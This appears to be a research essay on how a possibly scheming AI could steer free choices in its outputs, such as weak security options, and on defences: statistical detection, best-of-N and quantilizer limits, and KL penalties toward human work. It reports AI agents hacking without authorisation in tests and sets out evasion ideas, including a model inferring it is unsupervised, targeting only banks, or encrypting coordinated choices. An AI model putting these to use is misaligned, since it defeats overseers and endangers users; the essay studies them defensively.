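In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether audits at Anthropic would catch models that they had trained to sabotage the company. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and a model that steers through free choices would be much harder to catch.

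Later in 2026, testers did record serious misbehaviour of another kind. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test of hacking ability. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, though OpenAI's own tests found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

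These incidents make it harder to assume that current models stay within their instructions. But they are not examples of steering, because the agents broke rules outright and took actions that testers could identify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and there is especially little evidence about steering. UK AISI's research agenda lists a simple benchmark for exploitable-search failures as a project on which the institute knows of no earlier work.

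### How many samples reveal a bias

A benchmark of that kind would need many outputs from each model, because a single output is almost no evidence of bias. If a tester collects n login services and the model is equally likely to choose either option on a two-way choice, the share that take the weak option will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For 100 services that is 5 percentage points, so a share of 60% is two standard deviations from the expected value, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance. A model with a true rate of 60% would reach that threshold in only about half of such tests.

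To catch such a model four times in five, while falsely accusing a fair one 5% of the time, the tester needs

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194 programs.

The 1.96 sets the rate of false accusations, the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and 0.1 is the size of the bias. Because that size is squared, small biases take many more programs to detect, with a 51/49 split requiring about 19,600.

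Even 194 is optimistic, because it assumes that the tester knows which choice to examine. Checking all 20 choices in the login service, with the same overall risk of a false accusation, raises the number to about 370. The figure of 194 also assumes that an honest model would pick each option half the time, but Zhu and colleagues found that coding agents with no known hidden objective can favour one option almost every time. The tester would do better to compare the model with a trusted one. If the trusted model takes the weak option half the time and the tester must estimate that rate too, each model has to write about 390 programs.

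A model can also limit its steering to a few targets. For example, it might flip a coin for most customers but always give banks the weak option. If banks make up 1% of requests, the overall share of weak options is 50.5%, and a tester would need about 78,000 programs to distinguish that from a fair coin. A tester who thinks to check banks separately needs only six, because a fair coin gives the same result six times in a row just once in 32 tries.

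Faint differences spread over a whole dataset add up in the same way. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists from a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 53% of the time. The researchers concluded that the two kinds were not meaningfully separable, which is true of individual lists. But if the 3 points above chance are not a fluke, about 1,450 lists of each kind would be enough to show that the sources differ, and the student model trained on 10,000. Tang and colleagues found that in some small models, the frequency of each number, regardless of order, accounted for 40% to 92% of the effect. A tester could look for that part of the signal by counting how often each number appears and comparing the counts with those from ordinary lists.

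Counting one choice at a time can miss coordination between choices. Suppose a model always takes the weak option on an odd number of the three security choices, and picks at random among the four ways to do so. It weakens all three in a quarter of its programs and exactly one in the rest. Each choice is then weak half the time, and knowing one doesn't help predict either of the others. Tests of single choices or pairs therefore couldn't distinguish this model from one that made each choice by an independent coin flip. But the coin-flipping model would write a program with no weaknesses one time in eight, and this model never does. This model also writes programs with all three weaknesses twice as often as the coin-flipping model would.

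A tester who suspects such a rule can find it quickly. The 20 choices form 1,140 groups of three, and 16 programs are enough to check whether any group's count is always odd or always even, with less than a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test works because the rule is simple, and encryption would defeat it. A model can also coordinate its choices across programs, for example by basing a choice on the date. Every customer on a given day would then get the same weakness, but a tester who collected one program a day might see nothing unusual.

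A shared pattern would not settle whether a flaw was intended either. Wu and colleagues tested six agents on 450 tasks, and no agent produced a secure solution for 252 of them. If the agents had succeeded independently at their measured rates, that number would have been about 107. Differences in task difficulty could explain much of the gap. In almost every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, most working programs that wrote user input to a log let an attacker forge entries by adding line breaks. If a thousand services had the same flaw, it could therefore come from a hidden objective or from a habit that many models share, and the programs alone might not show which.

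## Limiting how strongly a search selects

A developer who cannot tell a hidden objective from a shared habit can still reduce the risk by having the search compare fewer candidates. Choosing among only a few candidates cannot make a rare output much more likely than it would be without the search, whatever its purpose.

### Best-of-N and the factor of N

For best-of-N sampling, the reference is the distribution of the model that writes the N candidates. The procedure can return an output only if it is among those candidates. An output that the model writes with probability p appears among them with probability at most N × p, so best-of-N makes any output, or any class of outputs, at most N times as likely as sampling once from the model. If one in a million of the model's outputs is harmful and N is 1,000, the procedure returns a harmful output at most once in a thousand uses on average.

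The scores determine how close the rate comes to that bound. If harmful outputs score higher than everything else, best-of-1,000 returns a harmful output whenever the 1,000 samples include one, which happens almost exactly once in a thousand uses. If harm and score are unrelated, the rate stays at one in a million.

The bound holds for any rule for choosing among the draws. Even a misaligned model that always picked the most harmful of the N candidates could not exceed the bound, as long as it had not helped write them.

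Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that the procedure returns output y when no two outputs have the same score:

P(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the share of the reference's outputs that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share that score lower. The two differ by p. For a ≥ b between 0 and 1, a^N − b^N is at most N(a − b), so this formula also gives the factor of N.

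Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, a formula that earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For N = 1,000, this bound is about 5.9 nats. But KL divergence is a poor measure for detecting increases in rare harms. Raising the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in a thousand, while keeping the relative probabilities of all other outputs the same, produces a divergence of only about 0.006 nats.

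### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to limit selection, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under the reference. The reference might be the actions a person would likely take. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference, and as q approaches zero it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action.

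The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the reference and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under the reference, so picking among them multiplies each one's probability by 1/q. All other actions get zero. An action on the boundary gets something in between, so for every action

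Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most ten times the reference's.

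Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher score under the same guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a search makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, the guarantee fails, because all of the hidden cost might come from that action. The best search therefore gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows and gives the rest none.

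Best-of-N has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, and a comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* describes it as simpler and almost as good. Without ties, best-of-10 beats a random output from the reference 10/11 of the time (90.9%), while a 0.1-quantilizer does so 95% of the time. For best-of-1,000 and a 0.001-quantilizer, the figures are 99.90% and 99.95%. The quantilizer's advantage is small, and it needs extra samples to find where the top fraction begins. Directly training a model to behave like a quantilizer would avoid this, but how to do so is an open problem, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter.

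The guarantee is weaker when ordinary actions have large hidden effects in both directions. Suppose half of the reference's actions do 100 units of hidden good and half do 100 units of hidden harm, so that on average it does no net harm. If the harmful half happens to score higher, a 0.5-quantilizer takes only harmful actions. The bound still holds, because the expected harm has only doubled from 50 to 100, but the benefits that used to offset it are gone. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when hidden benefits and harms are unlimited, quantilizers lose their guarantee altogether and plain imitation is the only strategy that has one.

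Carey's early experiments gave mixed results. In three simple games with flawed scores, ordinary reinforcement learning learned to score well while playing badly. The quantilizers did better, but they did not reliably beat plain imitation of human players. A 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better than imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only one of the three games in which the theory offered a guarantee.

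### Repeated selection

Evolutionary program search, as in AlphaEvolve, selects programs over many rounds. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the model's weights never change during such a search. But the programs the model reads do change, so after the first round it no longer samples from the original reference distribution.

Suppose that in each of k rounds the model writes N rewrites of the current program, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next round. Selection makes any particular rewrite at most N times as likely in each round, so after k rounds it can make a program up to N^k times as likely as it would be if the model made k rewrites in a row without selection. Three rounds of ten rewrites produce only 30 programs but allow a factor of 1,000.

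Real searches can come close to this limit. For example, a harmful program might require three particular rewrites, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being written and each scoring highest in its round. Without selection, the model completes all three once in a million runs. If the search keeps the best of ten rewrites in each round, it finds each step 9.6% of the time and all three about 0.09% of the time, roughly 870 times as often. Writing 30 complete programs and keeping the best would raise the rate at most 30-fold.

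Selection favours only changes that affect the score. A weak option that does not affect the score can still spread by accident if an early high-scoring program contains it and later programs inherit it. This does not change the chance that the final program has the weakness, but a family of programs may share it.

Counting the candidates is also hard. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), language-model agents test changes locally before they submit a program, so the number of formal evaluations understates how many alternatives they have compared. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, most of the programs that AlphaEvolve evolves are themselves search procedures, and each one searches for the best construction it can find within a time limit. A developer who relies on the factor of N would have to count these inner searches too.

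Two reports show repeated selection going wrong in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search sometimes exploited flaws in its scoring, and the evolved probes improved less on test measures than the researchers had expected. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system that repeatedly revised a prompt to score better with an automated judge. After one revision adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

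The effects of selection can also compound across separate requests. MIRI's announcement says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the login service shows why. Suppose 20 different services each involve a choice between two options, one of them weak, and an attack works only if all 20 take the weak option. If the model flips a coin each time, that happens about once in a million. If a search compares ten candidates for each service and returns a weak one whenever it can, all 20 services are weak 98% of the time. Yet the search at most doubles each service's chance of being weak, so if each weak service did separate damage, the expected total would at most double. The bounds therefore suit low-stakes settings in which harms add up, and give little protection against plans that combine many outputs.

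### When the score is wrong

Most research on how hard to search concerns reward over-optimization, a different danger from steering. A score is usually an estimate of quality, and a strong enough search finds outputs whose scores are too high. In 2022 Gao and colleagues studied how the score keeps rising as optimization continues, while true quality first improves and then declines. Later work has explained this pattern for best-of-N sampling and looked for ways to avoid the decline.

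Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N can fall short of a better model. For quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the bound is

C × log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The coverage C is large when the reference rarely produces the better model's answers, and ε is the scorer's typical error on the reference's outputs. The first term shrinks with more draws because they are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because more draws turn up more answers that the scorer rates wrongly. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at N = 100 and reaches 1 at N = 10,000, where the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows at about this rate. They also warn that developers may have no way to know the best N for a given request.

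Their alternative separates the strength of selection from the number of draws. It gives each output a weight that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold, then accepts or rejects outputs at random according to their weights. A parameter β limits the weights, so no output becomes more than roughly 1/β times as likely, however many candidates the procedure draws. A quantilizer has a similar cap.

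Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline using a learned scorer and a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. They also tested a remedy they call caution. A second network learns to predict the scorer's internal features on typical answers. The procedure uses this network's prediction error to measure how unusual an answer is, and subtracts a multiple of that error from the answer's score. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

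| Test | Best-of-N, best result at any N | Best-of-N, N = 512 | With caution, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the score and picking the least unusual answer did even better, at 22.1%. Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on GSM8K, so the method carried over to unfamiliar problems. But the scorer was evidently unreliable on BIG-Bench Hard, and a good test suite would not fail so badly.

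The decline is not inevitable. Wahi points out that a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-N loses nothing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which decline must happen and shows how to tune the strength of selection to avoid it. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-N is optimal, if N is well chosen, when methods are judged by how often their answers beat the reference's. They also propose a variant that avoids the harm done by too large an N. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why combining several scorers also helps.

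Steering can happen even when the scorer ranks outputs correctly, as long as some choices don't affect the score. All passing login services get the same score, so best-of-N leaves the three security choices as the sampler made them, and lowering N does not help.

A small change to the score can bring over-optimization back. Suppose the company adds a bonus for speed. A program that checks a secret code and stops at the first wrong character is slightly faster than a safe one, but its timing leaks hints about the code. If nothing else affects speed, best-of-10 returns a leaky program unless all ten candidates are safe, so the share of leaky programs rises from 50% with a single draw to 99.9%. A smaller N would lower that share, but not below 50%.

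### The sampler, common harms and the cost of searching less

Both bounds are multiples of the reference's own rate of harm, so they assume that the reference is not steering. If a misaligned model writes all the candidates and takes the weak option every time, the company gets a weak service even at N = 1. A sampler can learn bad behavior from very little data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) trained models on solutions to an arithmetic puzzle where they could also tamper with the tests. When 1% of the examples contained such cheating, the models learned it, and it resurfaced in later reinforcement learning. A sampler's bias in the free choices of a large program would be much harder to find than cheating on this puzzle, which is easy to measure.

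With a trusted sampler, the bounds protect against rare harms but not common ones. In tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, about 30% of the working programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote were insecure. At that rate, the factor-of-N bound already exceeds 100% when N is 4. Ties can cause problems for quantilizers too, because Carey's definition allows tied actions to appear in any order. If the programs with all three weaknesses came first, a 1/8-quantilizer would return only those programs. Its guarantee would still hold, because the coin-flipping reference already writes such programs one time in eight. The company can prevent this by ordering ties at random, but the quantilizer would then return such programs as often as the reference does.

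In the discussion under *Unexploitable search*, one reply assumed that best-of-N would nearly always give good outputs. This would be true if bad outputs were rare among the high-scoring ones. *How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a related way to restrict an untrusted system, and a commenter there argued that bad outputs are not rare among the high-scoring ones, because there are far more ways to build an insecure system than a secure one. The commenter imagined an AI that plans a research project and may choose between two respectable databases. Choosing the one with a history of unsafe default passwords could be enough to let outsiders steal the AI.

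Another participant objected that picking between two random plans is weaker than choosing the database freely. If half of all plans use the unsafe database, a malicious selector can get it 75% of the time from two plans and 99% of the time from seven. The post's author replied that accidental insecurity is a separate and easier problem, and that an elaborate backdoor, such as one that exploits a compiler bug, should be very rare among valid programs. Limiting selection is most useful against such rare harms, provided the sampler does not produce them on purpose.

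Limiting how strongly a search selects reduces its performance, most of all on hard problems. If only one output in 100,000 solves a problem, a single-round search needs roughly 100,000 draws, and its bound is useful only against harms much rarer than one in 100,000. Developers are also finding ways to get more out of large searches. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce sets of different solutions. The advantage over standard training grew with the size of the search, and in evolutionary search the new models solved problems that conventionally trained ones could not.

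## Keeping outputs close to human work

Another way to restrain a search is to penalise it for writing what a trusted person would be unlikely to write, without limiting how long it runs. In the discussion under *Unexploitable search*, Greenblatt called a version of this a favourite approach. At any point in a model's answer, a person takes over and continues as effectively and safely as they can. Training then penalises the model's KL divergence from the way people continue. Paying people to do this for every answer would be infeasible, so a second model learns to imitate their continuations and supplies the probabilities needed to calculate the penalty.

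### The training objective

Apart from the choice of reference, this is the KL penalty that ordinary training often uses. Training adjusts the model's distribution π over answers y to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the visible reward, π_ref is the reference distribution and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows how to charge the penalty one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token costs β times the logarithm of the model's probability for it divided by the reference's.

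The exact solution multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Lambert derives it in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models. Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so they keep the relative odds they had under the reference. This makes the method attractive for search that can be exploited, because the choice between equally rewarded answers then depends on the reference.

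If a careful engineer independently takes the secure option with probability 0.9 on each of the three security choices in the login service, a model at the exact optimum would do the same. Of its passing programs, 72.9% would have no weaknesses and 0.1% would have all three. When each choice was a coin flip, both figures were 12.5%.

A model that always takes the three weak options has a divergence of at least ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, from this engineer. A model that always takes the three secure options has a divergence of only 3 × ln(1/0.9), or 0.32 nats. The human reference therefore penalizes the weak options more than the secure ones, whereas the coin-flipping reference penalized both equally. The tests alone did not penalize the steering model, but with β = 0.01 the divergence penalty lowers its reward by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1.

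Real training only approaches the optimum, so small losses may remain. A model that takes the weak options only for banks, which make up 1% of requests, loses about 0.0007 on average.

### What a limit in nats allows

In a long program, 6.9 nats can be a small share of the total divergence. Suppose a trained model differs from its reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token (an invented figure). A 2,000-token program then has a total divergence of 100 nats, and the three weak options account for less than 7% of it. A limit of 100 nats per program would leave ample room for them.

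A general bound shows how far a limit on divergence restrains a rare event. Let p be the event's probability under the reference, q its probability under the trained model, and K the limit in nats. Sorting all outputs into two groups, those where the event happens and those where it does not, cannot increase the divergence, so

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The entropy of a two-way choice is at most ln 2, and −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative. Therefore

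q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

The table shows the highest probability this bound permits for events of different rarity.

| Probability under the reference | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 5 nats | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 25% | 82% | no restraint |
| 1 in a million | 12% | 41% | 77% |
| 1 in a trillion | 6% | 21% | 39% |

The bound depends on the logarithm of p, so making an event a thousand times rarer under the reference lowers it only modestly. Limits on selection restrain rare harms much better. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples produces a one-in-a-million harm in at most one in a thousand uses. That procedure diverges from the reference by at most 5.9 nats, but a KL limit of 5.9 nats would allow the same harm in up to 48% of uses.

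The penalty is more useful against harms that require many unlikely steps. Roger (2024), in *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, gives the example of complex actions to fool people combined with advanced attacks on a monitoring model. If such an attack needs a string of 100 tokens, and each has a probability of 1/20 under the reference, the penalty for writing it reliably is about 300 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for a weak security option that tired engineers sometimes choose.

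The limit is absolute only for events with zero probability under the reference (p = 0), because giving such an event any positive probability makes the divergence infinite.

### Why imitating whole answers can fail

A penalty gives no protection if the reference itself steers toward harmful outputs, and the same is true of a limit on selection. Greenblatt was therefore reluctant to use a base model, one trained only to predict text, as the reference. A base model might be scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), and one too weak to scheme might be much less capable than a human.

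Roger explains how training a model on human work, which seems an obvious alternative, could go wrong. Roger assumes that the model is scheming and knows how its developers train and use it, that training tasks look like ordinary ones, and that a small number of actions can't cause a catastrophe.

Keeping outputs close to human work is easier when each answer is a single token. Suppose a company wants a model to label a billion pieces of code as buggy or clean. People label a random 1%, and the model trains on those labels before labelling the rest. The model cannot tell which pieces people have labelled, so training soon removes any tendency to make deliberate errors. Roger estimates that the model would make at most a few deliberate errors on the training set, and so at most a few hundred across the billion.

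Long answers give the model a clue that training is over. During training, it predicts each word from preceding text that a human wrote, but afterwards it has written the earlier part of the answer itself. Its imitation of human writing will contain mistakes, and detecting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. For instance, a model trained to write functions of exactly 100 lines may often miss the target, yet it could easily check a finished function's length.

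A scheming model halfway through writing a login service could notice such a slip and conclude that no human wrote the first half. It would then know that the task can't come from the training set, and that it can take the weak option on every remaining choice. This could happen in up to 99% of tasks. Spot checks would expose blatant misbehaviour, but they require people to recognise the harm, and imitation was attractive because it didn't require that.

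Current models can sometimes recognise text that is not their own. *Prefill awareness* (2026) tests whether models notice when researchers insert or edit text in their earlier replies. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9% to 35% of insertions that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms. In Roger's scenario, a model must instead recognise its own text where a human's might have been, but both tasks depend on distinguishing text the model wrote from text it didn't.

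### Human continuations of model-written text

In theory, developers can avoid the clue by training on one word at a time. If answers have at most ten words, people first answer 0.1% of the tasks, and a model learns to predict the first word of their answers. This model then writes the first word for another 0.1% of the tasks, people complete those answers, and a second model learns to predict the second word. The process continues until ten models can write an answer together. Each model has then trained on the kind of beginning it will see in use, including any mistakes by earlier models. Roger puts the rate of deliberate failure at no more than about one in a million for each model, or one in 100,000 for the ten together.

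A long program would need thousands of models, so Roger proposes a practical version with a single one:

1. People solve 0.5% of the tasks, and the model trains on their full answers.
2. The model answers a new task, and the developers cut its answer into chunks of k words.
3. From the start of the answer and from the end of each chunk, people write the next k words as they would continue from that point.
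4. The model trains on these human-written chunks. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until people have worked on 1% of the tasks.

Training now includes many texts that a model began and a human continued. When a model detects its own mistake, that mistake no longer implies that the model is unsupervised, because in training human writing often follows such mistakes.

Each chunk must be too short for the model to become confident that it wrote the recent words itself. To choose k, developers can train classifiers to distinguish human text from model text and shorten the chunks until the classifiers are never very confident. Roger suggests about 200 words for larger versions of 2024's language models, and expects the human work on each task to cost less than ten times as much as one full answer. The conjectured rate of deliberate failure is about one in ten million, but no experiment supports that figure.

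A reference for a KL penalty is harder to train than a stand-alone imitator because it has to score text written by a model that reinforcement learning has changed, and that text may look unlike human work from the start. Roger expects that k may then have to be much smaller, which would require more human writing. One reply suggested also having another model rewrite both human and model text to remove the quirks that distinguish them while preserving the meaning.

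After a reader pointed out the similarity, Roger added a note that the word-by-word version is very close to forward training and the chunked version to DAgger, both existing methods. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and tested it on character recognition, a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes DAgger as a loop in which a mixture of the expert and the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation that arises, and the learner trains on everything collected so far.

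DAgger addresses unintentional mistakes. A program that learns to drive only from a good driver's laps has never seen the track from its edge, so one error leads to more, and the total can grow with the square of the number of steps. In Roger's scenario, a scheming model deliberately exploits the same unfamiliarity. Someone replying under the post concluded that catastrophe requires both a motive and text unfamiliar enough for the model to recognise it as such. They also accepted that DAgger's mathematical guarantees apply, under assumptions that seem reasonable for neural networks but that nobody can prove.

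The scheme depends on people being able to write the kind of text the model writes. *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* considers future models whose reasoning is not in readable language. People could still demonstrate final answers for such a model, but they could not write its reasoning.

### What an uncertain imitator leaves open

An imitator with no aims of its own can still be a poor reference. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) studies an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers many hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves and adjusts the weight of each as evidence arrives. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator does not know enough to rule out some actions the person would never take, so it has to give them some probability. A model trained to seek reward can find those actions and rely on them.

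The login service shows how cheap this can be. Suppose the imitator is 99% sure that the engineer takes each weak option independently with probability 0.1, but allows a 1% chance that the engineer always takes weak options. In a larger program with 20 security choices, its probability for 20 weak options in a row is

0.99 × 0.1^20 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01.

The penalty for always writing such a program is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. It would have been 46 nats if the imitator had been certain of the first hypothesis. After the first few weak options, the imitator infers that the engineer is careless and predicts the rest, so those add almost nothing to the model's penalty.

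Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. Let E be a simple event that has not happened yet, such as the first request dated 2030. For every hypothesis about the person, there is another that agrees with it until E happens and then switches to pursuing reward. No past data can distinguish the two. The imitator prefers simple hypotheses, and each extra bit in the program that describes a hypothesis halves its starting weight. The switching version therefore keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight, where

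Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the reward function, E is the event, v is the target reward, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. A model can behave normally until E and then pursue near-maximal reward, with a total divergence of about Δ bits however long it continues.

More human data hardly helps, because as more is added, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

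The theorem is about an imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a teacher and another a student. Reinforcement learning changed only the teacher, rewarding it more when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the researchers designed the teacher's network so that its divergence from the reference model, the original Mixtral, could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

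With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies became empty too, and the classifier rated each one as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once both sides were sending empty messages, the reference model predicted more of them, so continuing added very little divergence. This teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the same length. With 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages only some of the time.

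GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of cases and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. A low average divergence per token therefore provides little reassurance when an answer is long.

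A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly fails to respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If so, the 10-nat teacher was further from real people than from the model that imitated them. This is possible because a model can be close to an imitator that gives some probability to everything a person does, yet have an infinite KL divergence from the person.

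The silent teacher exploited a flawed reward, which is different from steering, and the worst effect was that it seemed condescending. The experiment is relevant to login services because always taking the weak option, like staying silent, is a simple pattern. An imitator may be slow to rule out such a pattern and may quickly predict more of it once it starts.

Changing the measure of distance would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues also considered total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction instead of by ratio. They prove that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted person.

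### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would instead change the imitator so that it keeps the hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis has the engineer taking a weak option 10% of the time and a secure one 90%, while another has 0.1% and 99.9%. The imitator then takes the weak option 0.1% of the time and the secure one 90%. The remaining 9.9% of the time, it asks a human instead of choosing.

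If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses it keeps, this imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person would. A KL limit against the imitator is then at least as strict as one against the person. In the example with 20 weak options, the suspicion that the engineer might be careless would no longer reduce how much those options count toward the KL limit, because the imitator uses the probability from the more careful hypothesis.

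The imitator's requests for help become rarer with time, and the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Several ordinary models, one for each hypothesis, might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis.

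### The human-level ceiling

Pfau objected that KL divergence measures word choice, so a model might satisfy the penalty through details such as variable names, just as it could satisfy an entropy bonus. Greenblatt replied that the penalty was no more vulnerable to this than Pfau and Irving's proposal. Pfau then read Roger's account, realised that Greenblatt meant something different from an ordinary KL penalty, and raised two other concerns: the method would hold models back once they passed human ability, and it would need people to write continuations during training. Pfau wanted a method for AI systems doing very advanced AI research, and did not want to assume that suitable people would be available.

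The first concern describes a penalty more than a strict limit. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* found that, in chess and Go, search with a KL penalty towards imitated human play performed better than imitation alone. A solution that people would find once in 100,000 attempts uses 11.5 nats, which a long program's allowance could cover. But an equally unusual act of sabotage uses the same amount, so an allowance large enough for ideas that people almost never have is also large enough for three weak security options.

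Roger's post acknowledges that pure imitation may not perform well enough, because it cannot discover new ways of reasoning. One partial solution is to have people write better answers with a trained assistant's help, then train a stronger assistant on those answers. Each round would slightly increase the rate of deliberate failure. This method eases the limit on ability, but it still needs people to help write the answers.

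Greenblatt argued that the penalty directly discourages actions that would look highly anomalous to a human, and that such actions probably overlap with sabotage. Developers could also combine it with other measures that tend to favour harmless outputs and leave fewer acceptable answers. Greenblatt doubted that Pfau and Irving's proposal, which does not use human work, would do better.

Pfau acknowledged that cheap access to capable people might make Greenblatt's method preferable, but asked how many human continuations it would need and how long training would take to correct a model that started out malicious. For example, the model might import an insecure software package in the first chunk of a program. A person who continues from there may keep using the package, so the later chunks would look normal and only the line that imported it would incur a penalty.

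Pfau also wanted an experiment comparing the two methods. Greenblatt pointed to early experiments by Roger, probably those in Roger (2024), in *Best-of-n with misaligned reward models for Math reasoning*. They measure the danger without testing this remedy. A small model wrote many solutions to mathematics problems, and a weak classifier scored them. Roger then replaced the classifier with a hostile scorer that chose the solution with the highest value of

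(1 − ε)R_weak − εR_strong,

where R_strong is a stronger model's judgement of whether the solution is correct. When ε is small, the scorer mostly follows the weak classifier but breaks near-ties in favour of worse reasoning. The share of correct answers fell by a large amount before the weak score dropped, and Roger concluded that a smaller N would have been better in this setting. So a selector can do real damage inside a small amount of slack. Roger cautions that best-of-N does not capture the dynamics of real training, and that a misaligned model writing the solutions would face a harder task than one choosing among them.

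### Whether developers still use the penalty

Several recent training recipes have no KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own group tested a small penalty while training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

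Lambert attributes the change partly to verifiers, which are harder to over-optimise than learned reward models. Developers of agents now worry more about the gap between the model being trained and the slightly different version that generates its attempts. The new methods limit that gap, which keeps training stable but does not keep the model's outputs close to human work.

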